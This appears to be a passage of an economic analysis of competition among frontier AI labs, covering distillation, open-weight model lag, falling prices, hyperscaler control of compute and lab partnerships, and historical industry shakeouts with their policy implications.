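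The most disputed way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many tasks, collects its answers and any reasoning it displays, discards the answers that fail a check, and trains its own model to produce the rest. This gives the developer worked solutions without doing most of the trial and error behind them. The developer still needs chips, a decent model to start from, and access to the stronger model. The stronger model's owner can restrict that access by hiding the reasoning, limiting use or closing accounts.

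In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors. It is less clear how much distillation has helped the Chinese labs. In November Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

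Each side has an interest in its answer, and test scores can't show which is right, because a distilled model and an independently trained one can score the same. It would be a better test if American labs withheld their strongest models for longer or policed access more strictly. Chinese labs should then fall further behind if distillation is the main cause of their progress, but roughly keep pace if they have other strengths.

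Open weights save followers even more work, since a company with no model of its own can download one, adapt it and sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. That limits what a leader can charge for anything but its best models. Even so, most customers still choose closed models despite the higher price. On OpenRouter, open models gained share until August 2025, then fell back to about 25% of usage by December.

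Switching is technically easy for many developers. A marketplace like OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5% and lets them try a rival's model without connecting their software to a new supplier, though they may still have to rebuild their workflows.

### Prices and turnover

If followers catch up, buyers should see more suppliers and lower prices. The OECD's policy brief, dated June 24, 2026, has the broadest evidence on both. The OECD collects prices and test results for models sold through cloud platforms, and combines the test results into a quality index. Each month it finds the lowest price at each level of quality. The models sold at those prices make up what it calls the AI Economic Frontier.

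Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active text models from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same 27 months, roughly halving each year. The number of developers on the price-performance frontier rose from two to eight over three years. In earlier work with the same approach, André and colleagues found that cheaper and better models replaced 30% of the models on the frontier every month. At that rate, about half of the models on the frontier are replaced within two months and nearly all within a year.

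A developer can reach this frontier with a fairly weak model, as long as nobody sells an equally good one for less. The eight developers are therefore not all competing to build the most capable model. The OECD also measures prices per token (a word or part of a word), and AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so a customer's bill can rise while the index falls.

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of quality fell even more steeply. By December 2025, state-of-the-art performance from 2023 cost about a thousandth as much. Yet the average price customers paid per token barely changed during 2025, apparently because they kept switching to better models.

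Leading models didn't stay on top for long in 2025. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December had only about 20% of usage four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. The leading developer also changed, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each having the largest share of usage at some point in the year. A popular model doesn't secure its developer's position. xAI took a large share from Google and Anthropic in August 2025 with Grok Code Fast 1, but by October 2026 its best model ranked far below theirs.

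Newcomers, however, seldom offered closed models. The number of developers on OpenRouter almost doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85, but the number making closed models stayed at ten from April on. The turnover at the top therefore came mostly from established labs.

OpenRouter's users are mostly app developers, and programming makes up nearly half of recent usage, so the shares don't describe the whole market. Three of the paper's four authors had ties to Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to many of these models. The records also stop in December 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

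### The lag of open-weight models

More recent evidence comes from open-weight models, which outsiders can test and whose release dates are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

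The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it depends heavily on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4. Comparing models on their release days avoids this problem:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when its parameters came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
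| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

These figures show no clear trend since 2024. They do show that money alone doesn't determine a lab's position, because Moonshot is well ahead of Amazon, which has far more chips. The comparison doesn't show how much of Moonshot's lead over Amazon comes from skill and how much, if any, comes from distillation.

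Epoch AI averages the lag of open-weight models over every day in a period, which smooths out the effect of release dates. The average lag was four months from January to late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if the remaining difference could be due to chance. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the 2026 average rises to six months.

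The true lag is probably longer than these averages. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Open-weight developers may be tuning their models to the public tests. All of the estimates also leave out models that closed labs have finished but not released.

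Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more optimistic about the followers. It estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would close their gap of about 4.4 months in less than a year. Mozilla is a longtime advocate of open source, though, and its estimate came out before the latest closed models.

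A lag measured in days can also hide a growing gap in capability. If the frontier now moves twice as fast, a follower three months behind lacks as much capability as one six months behind did at the old rate. But to stay three months behind, the follower must also move twice as fast. The fairly steady lag therefore suggests that some of the leaders' acceleration is reaching followers, whether through their own use of AI or through copying.

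### What a permanent lead would look like

A small model shows how feedback and catching up combine. Let G be the leader's advantage in points on some test of capability. Each year it changes by:

change in G = a + (f − k) × G

Here, *a* is the extra progress the leader makes for reasons unrelated to its lead, such as having more chips. For each point of lead, feedback adds *f* points a year and catching up removes *k*.

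Suppose *a* is 6, *f* is 0.5 and *k* is 1.5. The gap settles at 6 points, where the lead's two effects combined cancel the leader's extra progress. If feedback doubles to 1.0, the gap grows to 12 points and settles there. If feedback reaches 1.5, the gap never settles, and above that it grows faster every year. The numbers are invented, but they show why a widening gap does not establish a permanent lead. Even with much stronger feedback, the gap can stop growing and leave followers a fixed distance behind.

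So far, leads seem to have eroded more than they have grown. No model matched GPT-4 in September 2023, but by Korinek and Vipra's count, 16 labs had surpassed it by November 2024. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. Since then, different labs have repeatedly taken the lead, prices have kept falling, and open-weight models have stayed within several months of the frontier. This evidence is a good guide to 2025, but it covers only public models and much of it predates the acceleration at Anthropic, so it is a weaker guide to 2027.

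The most useful new measurement would come from repeating METR's assessment at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the same tests. If one lab were accelerating faster than the others for several model generations in a row, its lead would probably be helping it pull further ahead. The tests would have to cover unreleased models and use private tasks. It would also help to know how long each lab uses a model internally before release, and whether that delay is growing.

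Customers' behaviour is a separate check on whether a lead will last. When a rival releases a better or cheaper model, usage should shift towards it within months, as it did on OpenRouter in 2025. If customers stopped switching and the leader could stop cutting its prices, the lead would be commercially durable, even if rivals' models were just as good.

A follower that matches the leader's model from last year can compete for much of the market, because many buyers don't need the newest model. Demirer and colleagues found that even at the 90th percentile of usage, customers chose models scoring about 0.6 on a scale where the best scored above 0.7. A model with year-old capabilities at a tenth of the price is a serious rival for translation or routine customer service, but a poor substitute for difficult programming. It also gives the follower much less help with AI research than the leader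 gets from its newest model.

Frontier models are also harder to pay for when competitors catch up quickly. Suppose a lab spends $16 billion on one new model a year and earns an extra $2 billion a month from it until an open-weight model catches up. The lab recovers its $16 billion if that takes eight months, but only $6 billion if it takes three. Customers would have plenty of cheap models to choose from, but fewer labs could afford to build the next frontier model.

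## Dependence on the owners of chips and data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, often from companies that own shares in them and sell competing models. The number of labs that can stay at the frontier therefore depends partly on a few suppliers, who influence the price of compute and which customers get it first.

### From chips to applications

Designers of AI chips, such as Nvidia, pay specialised manufacturers to make them. Data centre owners buy the chips, supply power and cooling, and either use the chips themselves or rent them out as a cloud service. Labs train and run their models on these chips, and the labs or their customers build the models into applications such as coding assistants.

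A company is vertically integrated if it controls several stages of production, which here are chips, data centres, models and applications. Google designs AI chips (TPUs), owns data centres, trains Gemini and builds it into its search engine and office software. Amazon designs Trainium chips and runs the largest cloud business, but its own models are behind the frontier. Microsoft has a large cloud business, Azure, and sells widely used office software, but relies heavily on OpenAI's models. Meta has data centres, a lab and popular apps, but no cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic make models and applications, and pay other companies for chips and data centres.

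Vertical integration can save a lab a lot of money. When Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company, the price covers Nvidia's profit as well as the cloud company's. Google pays neither when it trains Gemini on TPUs in its own data centres, although it pays Broadcom, which supplies the chips.

### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

The largest owners of data centres are known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the main vendors have sold, then uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out who bought them. It converts different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 based on peak speed, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

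The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China, and peak speed is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is. The rise in the hyperscalers' share is still plausible given how much they spend. Their capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Total AI capital spending was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and was taking up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

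Ownership of compute is less concentrated than consumer use of AI models, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about 10%, which implies an HHI of at least 1,150. The HHI was probably below the 1,800 threshold in the US merger guidelines, since no company owned more than Google. But a lab can't rent most of this compute, because Meta has no cloud business and Google assigns only about half of its AI compute to its cloud.

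Hyperscalers also use their chips for much more than frontier models, including choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI concluded that the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for each of them:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
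|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which Epoch AI converted into chips, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave almost the same result. Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it is based mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how much of the parent's compute goes to the lab.

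The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If new chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, and the labs used 38% of them. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the labs used just over half. The labs' share was therefore probably less than half.

As long as other users hold so much compute, a lab with enough money can outbid them instead of waiting for new chips. This option won't last if the leading labs keep growing faster than the supply. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the total each year. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five. After that, they could barely grow faster than chip production. Suppliers would have more power over prices but would depend on two customers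 for most of their business.

### How a partnership works

A hyperscaler's partnership with a lab usually combines an investment with a supply contract. The hyperscaler buys shares or lends money, and may provide part of the funding as credits usable only for its own cloud services. The lab promises to spend a minimum amount on those services over several years. The hyperscaler can also sell the lab's models to its own cloud customers, under an agreement about who gets the revenue.

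When a cloud company invests in a lab, much of the money may come back as payment for compute. Suppose the company invests $5 billion and the lab spends it all on the company's compute. If that compute costs $3 billion to supply, the cloud company has in effect paid $3 billion for shares that would cost anyone else $5 billion. The discount shrinks when compute is scarce, because the company could have rented the same chips to another customer.

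OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft was originally exclusive. Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud, although they normally launch first on Azure. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and other intellectual property until 2032, but its rights are no longer exclusive.

Anthropic's stock market filing gives much more detail about its agreements. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms with Amazon and Google, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives a higher minimum for Google, taken from the amended filing. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure dates from October 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026). *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* (The Next Web) reports Microsoft's 27%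 stake in OpenAI.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 27% | At most 12%, unless Amazon waives the limit | At most 14.99%, unless Google waives the limit |
| Share purchases in spring 2026 | None announced | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Further financing | None announced | Up to $15 billion | Up to $20 billion |
| Lab's spending commitment | $250 billion | At least $110 billion | At least $121.3 billion |

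Anthropic generally has to pay the minimum amounts in these agreements even if it uses less compute than they cover. It can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the problem.

The further financing also has conditions. Amazon provides its $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones, so the investment grows with Amazon's sales. Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so some of the money could be delayed when Anthropic most needs it.

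OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total, as *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports. If a customer pays OpenAI $100, Microsoft gets $20, on top of anything OpenAI pays it for compute. If the customer buys an OpenAI model through Azure instead, Microsoft keeps the full $100. Microsoft used to pass about $20 of that to OpenAI, but OpenAI gave up this income in exchange for the right to sell elsewhere, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

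When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic pays for the compute and reportedly gives the cloud company about half of the remaining revenue. On a $100 sale that needs $40 of compute, the cloud company would receive $30, plus its profit on the compute. According to Epoch AI, these payments reportedly totalled $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue.

### What has changed since the FTC's study

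*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the report, which draws on the companies' internal documents, the deals gave the cloud companies rights to equity and revenue, along with varying degrees of exclusivity and influence over the labs' decisions, and committed the labs to spending on cloud services. FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and for the labs to switch clouds, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. They did not find that the partnerships were illegal.

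Exclusivity has mostly disappeared since then. OpenAI now buys compute from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. Anthropic has added Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI to its original suppliers, Amazon and Google.

Switching costs remain a concern, though in a different form. A lab can now send new work to whichever supplier suits it best, but it must keep making minimum payments to its old suppliers. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion in total, with some payments running until 2036.

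The labs reveal a lot to their suppliers. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud providers may learn about its business and compute needs in ways that "could inform their competitive strategies" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### Whether the labs are subordinate partners

Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that even the best-known labs are "subordinate partners" of the hyperscalers. A hyperscaler earns money from a lab's compute bills, its stake in the lab and the lab's sales, and can still build a competing model if that looks more profitable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, adds that the hyperscalers benefit whatever happens to the cost of AI, because they can charge more for compute if it stays scarce and run their own AI products more cheaply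 if models become more efficient.

Some of the evidence for this view is out of date. Kshirsagar relies partly on Microsoft's exclusive supply of compute to OpenAI, which has ended. AI Now thought OpenAI was unlikely to make much money from ChatGPT's users, but OpenAI's revenue has since passed $40 billion a year. But exclusivity gave Microsoft real power while it lasted. Quartz (2026) cites reports that Microsoft considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over a $50 billion cloud deal shortly before agreeing to the new terms.

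Microsoft now also depends heavily on OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total. AIStockWire attributes all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion of AI compute contracts to OpenAI. It also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of contracts it tracks, although that total counts some optional spending at its maximum. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic may have used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A hyperscaler that cut off one of these labs would find it very hard to replace the lost business.

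Anthropic's suppliers cannot easily control it through their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that strategic business partners mainly hold shares without votes, while a trust elects most of the board and the founders control most other votes. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is larger, but still far from a majority.

Both labs are also trying to control more of their hardware. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon chips, which makes it easier to move between suppliers. It is also setting up data centres under its Anthropic Direct programme, with $125.2 billion of rent due over five years. Partners will still provide the buildings and power and manage the sites, so Anthropic will be able to choose its landlords but will still depend on them. OpenAI went further in October 2025, when it announced a plan to design its own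 chips with Broadcom. Those chips would reduce its dependence on Nvidia, but they would still need data centres, and Broadcom also supplies Google and Anthropic.

A lab with many suppliers can still be exposed to one of them, as Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI show. Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, nearly as much as it was spending on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. After early 2027, either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI trains competing models and could decide that it needs the chips itself.

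It is therefore too strong to call OpenAI and Anthropic subordinate to their suppliers in 2026, because they can play suppliers against each other and the suppliers need their business. That bargaining power comes from their size. A new lab can't promise a supplier $100 billion, so it has to accept worse terms or find a hyperscaler willing to sponsor it. The leading labs' greater independence may do little to help a fourth lab join them.

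### Possible remedies

One proposal is to require cloud companies to offer compute to all labs on equal terms, which would prevent them from denying chips to a promising rival. Kshirsagar compares this to the rules for American railways, which had to carry goods at regulated rates and couldn't charge a farmer more for having a valuable harvest. The case for a similar rule is strongest when chips are scarce. The price of an hour of chip time rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic warns that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

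A rule requiring equal terms would be hard to write because equal terms are hard to define. Anthropic gets lower prices under long contracts because it accepts the risk of paying for chips it might not use. If a newcomer could get the same price without that commitment, cloud companies would have less reason to build data centres in advance. If the rule allowed discounts for large commitments, the leading labs would keep most of their advantage. The rule also wouldn't increase the supply of chips, so a regulator would have to decide who waits. Kshirsagar notes that the US railway law of 1887 took nearly two decades to become effective, a period that would span several generations of AI hardware.

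Regulators could instead stop hyperscalers from favouring their own products. They could forbid a cloud company from giving its own lab priority access to chips, or from making its own model the only convenient choice in its office software. They could also restrict how hyperscalers use information about their customers. Kshirsagar points out that hyperscalers can see which applications are succeeding from how customers use their models, and then build competing products. The EU's Digital Markets Act already bans the large platforms it covers from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them.

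A ban on cloud companies using their customers' data looks practical, because a company can separate the staff who run its cloud from those who build its models, and auditors can check that separation. A ban on a company giving its own lab priority would be much harder to enforce, because chips used internally have no market price or contract to compare. That ban could also reduce competition. Google is one of only three frontier labs partly because it can train Gemini on its own chips and sell it through its own products. If Google had to give up those advantages, OpenAI and Anthropic might have one fewer serious competitor.

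Governments could also pay for compute and offer it to universities, small companies and developers of open-weight models. Kshirsagar favours public access to compute as a way to support open models, which anyone can build on without paying the price a hyperscaler wants. Public compute wouldn't require a regulator to set private prices, and users wouldn't have to give a competitor equity or information about their work.

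Cost is the main objection to a public compute programme. Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt, so matching the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost roughly $70 billion up front. The government would also have to keep replacing outdated chips, while OpenAI planned to triple its compute budget in 2026. Much of the money would go to Nvidia or to the hyperscalers that the programme was supposed to reduce dependence on. A smaller programme could still pay for useful experiments and decent open-weight models. It could support another frontier lab only if the government gave most of the compute to a single team, which would then depend on the government instead of a hyperscaler.

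## How young industries shrink to a few firms

Many new industries start with many small firms and end up with a few large ones. During this transition, which economists call a shakeout, most firms leave, a few grow, and the industry's output usually keeps rising. Sutton's theory explains why a few large firms can come to dominate such an industry, but not when the others leave. In frontier AI, the timing depends heavily on investors, because a lab that loses money can continue only while they expect it to become one of the large firms.

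### The American car industry

American car making had one of the most dramatic shakeouts on record. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) traces every company that sold cars commercially in the United States between 1895 and 1966.

| Period | New firms | Number of firms | Leaders' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1895–1900 | 69 in six years | Rising | |
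| 1907 | 82, the highest for any year | Rising | |
| 1909 | Still high | 272, the peak | |
| 1911–1922 | About 15 a year | Mostly falling | Ford and General Motors: 38% in 1911 |
| 1923–1941 | Very few | 9 by 1941 | Ford, General Motors and Chrysler: over 80% after 1930 |

Car sales grew strongly while the number of makers fell, so a lack of customers can't explain the exits. The winners started early, though they weren't the very first. Ford entered in 1903, and the main companies that merged into General Motors dated from 1901 to 1903. Chrysler emerged in 1924 from two struggling companies that were about twenty years old.

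Klepper's explanation is that research is worth more to a large firm. Suppose a better production method costs $50,000 to develop and saves $1 per car. A firm that makes 100,000 cars gains $50,000 after paying for the research, while a firm that makes 10,000 loses $40,000. Growing quickly is expensive, so firms that started early tend to be larger, do more research and pull further ahead. Rivals copy their improvements after a while, which pushes down the price of cars. Eventually the price is too low for a newcomer to start small and make a profit, and small firms already in the market can't survive a bad year.

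Frontier labs have a similar advantage, since a method that makes inference cheaper saves the most money for the lab with the most users.

### Whether a shakeout needs a trigger

Personal computers followed almost the same path as cars, with a peak of 286 firms in 1987, according to the Open University's *Live fast, die young*. In *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, Klepper and Simons (1997) compared cars with three other American industries that had sharp shakeouts: tyres, televisions and penicillin. They found that early entrants had gradually built a lead through many improvements, and that no single invention had set off the exits.

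Economists disagree about why the number of tyre makers fell. Jovanovic and MacDonald's *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994) attributes the wave of exits in the 1920s to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916 that favoured large factories. Yet 249 firms entered the industry between 1917 and 1922, according to Buenstorf and Klepper's *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*. This fits Jovanovic and MacDonald's model, in which a new technology draws firms in and then drives out those that fail to master it. The timing of entry therefore doesn't settle which explanation is right.

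Fast-moving industries tend to have their shakeouts sooner. *Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2007) links this to replacing equipment. When a firm's original machines become outdated, it has to decide whether to buy another set, and many firms leave the industry then. AI chips become outdated much faster than car factories, so labs and their suppliers face this decision sooner and more often than carmakers do.

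A shakeout isn't inevitable, though. The US Census Bureau working paper *Industry Shakeouts after an Innovation Breakthrough* (2024) looked for sudden, sustained surges of new firms across the American economy and found that most were not followed by a shakeout. Cars and tyres are famous partly because their shakeouts were so extreme. But the paper also found that most breakthroughs occurred in industries where large firms had little cost advantage. Frontier AI has enormous development costs, which makes it more like cars and tyres.

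### A model of which firms stay

*The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) models this history and applies the model to AI. In the model, small firms enter with high production costs. At random times, one of them finds a way to produce much more cheaply or develops a star product, and becomes large. Each success reduces the other firms' profits. Once there are enough large firms, the remaining small ones leave and no new ones replace them.

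The simplest case is a single small firm that is deciding whether to stay in the industry. Its value is:

J = (π + λV) / (r + λ)

- J is what the small firm is worth today.
- π is its yearly profit while it is small, which is negative if it loses money.
- λ is its chance per year of a breakthrough.
- V is what it would be worth as a large firm.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors demand.

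The formula follows from what an investor gets by holding the firm for a year. The investor receives π and has a chance λ that the firm's value jumps from J to V. Together these have to provide the return the investor demands:

rJ = π + λ(V − J)

Solving for J gives the formula. If J is positive, the firm stays, and if J is negative, it leaves.

Suppose a lab loses $2 billion a year, has a 10% chance per year of a breakthrough, and would be worth $40 billion if it had one. If investors demand a 10% annual return, J is (−2 + 0.1 × 40) / (0.1 + 0.1), or $10 billion, so the lab stays even though the expected wait for a breakthrough is ten years. If investors demand 20% and the value of a large firm falls to $18 billion, J is (−2 + 0.1 × 18) / (0.2 + 0.1), or about −$0.7 billion, so the lab leaves even though its technology is as good as before.

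J is positive exactly when λV is larger than the yearly loss, so a higher cost of capital can push J to zero or below only by lowering V. In Beraja and Buera's model, V is the yearly profit of a large firm in a settled industry divided by r, so a value of $40 billion at 10% implies a profit of $4 billion a year. At 20%, the same profit is worth only $20 billion, and J is zero.

| Case | Yearly profit if large | r | V | J |
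|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap capital | $4.0bn | 10% | $40bn | $10bn |
| Dearer capital | $4.0bn | 20% | $20bn | 0 |
| Dearer capital and slightly lower profits | $3.6bn | 20% | $18bn | −$0.7bn |
| Cheap capital, but rivals become large first | $1.8bn | 10% | $18bn | −$1.0bn |

The last row shows an ordinary shakeout, in which rivals' success makes it pointless to continue. A rise in the discount rate can also force a lab out, even if technology and expected profits stay the same. With these numbers, any rate above 20% drives out the small lab. A large firm would also lose half its value if the rate doubled, but it would still be profitable and have no reason to close.

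When several small firms are left, each may stay in the market hoping the others will quit first. Economists call this a war of attrition, and it can make a shakeout last for years. The exits are more abrupt if large firms have a big cost advantage. Small firms then earn almost nothing from current sales and stay only for the chance to become large, so they all leave once there is no room for another large firm. In Beraja and Buera's numerical example, this happens when a large firm's cost per unit is half that of a small one.

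The model fits frontier AI imperfectly because its large firms never lose their position, but real labs can fall behind, as xAI did. If a large lab has a 10% chance each year of falling behind for good, and investors demand a 10% annual return, its $4 billion of yearly profit is worth 4 / (0.1 + 0.1), or $20 billion. This risk reduces the small lab's expected payoff from becoming large as much as doubling the discount rate would. Rapid turnover among the leaders therefore makes first place less worth investing in, even though it may look encouraging to newcomers.

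### Whether governments can wait

Beraja and Buera used the model to study when a government should help small firms, and concluded that it can often wait. When firms enter mainly for the chance to become large, a government can promise to subsidise small firms if the industry becomes too concentrated, and do nothing until then. For example, if the market would settle at two large firms but three would be better for the public, the government steps in only after the second firm has become large. It then pays small firms enough to keep trying until a third becomes large. By the time it steps in, it also knows much more about the industry's costs and customers. In some cases the market reaches the best available result without any help.

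To see how well this applies to AI, Beraja and Buera compared large and small firms in 155 digital and AI industries, using data on venture-backed companies. In the typical industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size was about 40 times as large as one at the 10th, compared with 33 times among American car makers when their number peaked. Because a wider gap means that firms compete mainly for the chance to become large, Beraja and Buera inferred that governments can wait longer before intervening in most of these industries than they could have with cars. They also found that the number of firms had peaked only recently in almost all of the industries, so any shakeout was at an early stage.

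This is fairly weak evidence about frontier labs. The data sort companies into five bands by number of employees, and the top band runs from 251 to 10,000, so companies of very different sizes count as equally large. For cars, Beraja and Buera measured size by sales, and their source listed only about 55 makers at the peak, while a fuller register listed about 275. The missing makers were mostly small, so the true ratio for cars was probably higher than 33, perhaps higher than the figure for AI. The data also group companies into broad categories such as "Deep and Machine Learning", which can be full of young start-ups even if only three labs compete at the frontier.

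The policy result has two exceptions. First, a government may need to promise very large subsidies to encourage firms to enter early, then be tempted to pay less once they have entered. If firms expect that, the government has to start paying sooner, though most of the help can still come late. Second, a large firm may be able to block its rivals cheaply, as a hyperscaler might by denying chips to competing labs. If competition authorities can't stop it, the government has to be ready to support small firms as soon as one firm becomes large.

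The OECD is more worried about delay. It accepts that early action may hamper innovation, but warns that waiting may leave concentration entrenched and hard to undo. Baer and Wheeler (2026) similarly argue in *Too little, too late* that after-the-fact antitrust enforcement is too slow for technology markets.

The case for acting early seems stronger for frontier labs. In Beraja and Buera's model, a small firm faces the same fixed cost whenever it enters, so a late subsidy works as well as an early one. But if training costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year, a government that waits two years will have to help a newcomer pay about twelve times as much. It is much more reasonable for a government to wait before helping companies that build applications on existing models, because they can still enter cheaply.

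### Who took over after earlier busts

Investors can also withdraw from a whole industry at once. AI is usually compared to the American railways, which went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026). In the early 1870s, spending on railway building reached $400 million a year, nearly 5% of the economy. The bank of Jay Cooke, a leading railway financier, failed in 1873. More than 100 railways went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, as Tiarsmith (2026) recounts in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*.

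Kshirsagar compares the railways with two later cases:

| Industry | Bust | Who ended up in control | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Panic of 1873 | By the early 1900s, seven financial groups held two-thirds of US track | Track that stayed useful for about 40 years |
| Electricity | Collapse of Samuel Insull's utility empire, 1932 | Regional monopolies | Power plants and lines with lives of 40–50 years |
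| Telecoms | Bankruptcies of 2000–2003, including WorldCom | A few large carriers, such as Verizon and Level 3 | Fibre-optic cable, much of it still in use |

The banker J. P. Morgan reorganised bankrupt railways into larger systems, while in telecoms, surviving carriers bought their failed competitors. Both busts left their industries more concentrated.

The newcomers who benefited were customers of these industries. Farmers could ship grain to distant markets, factories could rearrange their machinery around electric motors, and internet companies could reach users through cables that others had paid for. Kshirsagar argues that investors lost money in all three busts but society gained, because the equipment lasted for decades and its owners couldn't capture most of the value it created.

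A new AI lab would be a customer for compute, as internet companies were for bandwidth. An AI bust could therefore help newcomers if it left behind a lot of cheap, useful compute.

### Whether old AI chips would help newcomers

Kshirsagar doubts that a newcomer could compete by buying a failed company's chips. He estimates that AI chips stay useful for only one to three years, because heavy use wears them out and newer chips soon make them uncompetitive. In his example, an over-indebted data centre fails in 2027 and a newcomer buys its two-year-old Nvidia H100s cheaply, but they are little use against rivals with the latest hardware. Only companies with huge profits from other businesses could keep replacing their chips, so Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would survive.

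Chip owners usually assume much longer lives in their accounts. If a chip's price is, hypothetically, $30,000, it costs its owner $5,000 a year over six years or $10,000 a year over three. An owner who sets customer prices assuming six years will lose money if the chip lasts only three. In *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar (2025) accepts that old chips find buyers, but argues that they sell for too little to justify assuming five- or six-year lives. He adds that the likely sellers and buyers are largely the same companies, so they couldn't all limit their losses by selling old chips to one another.

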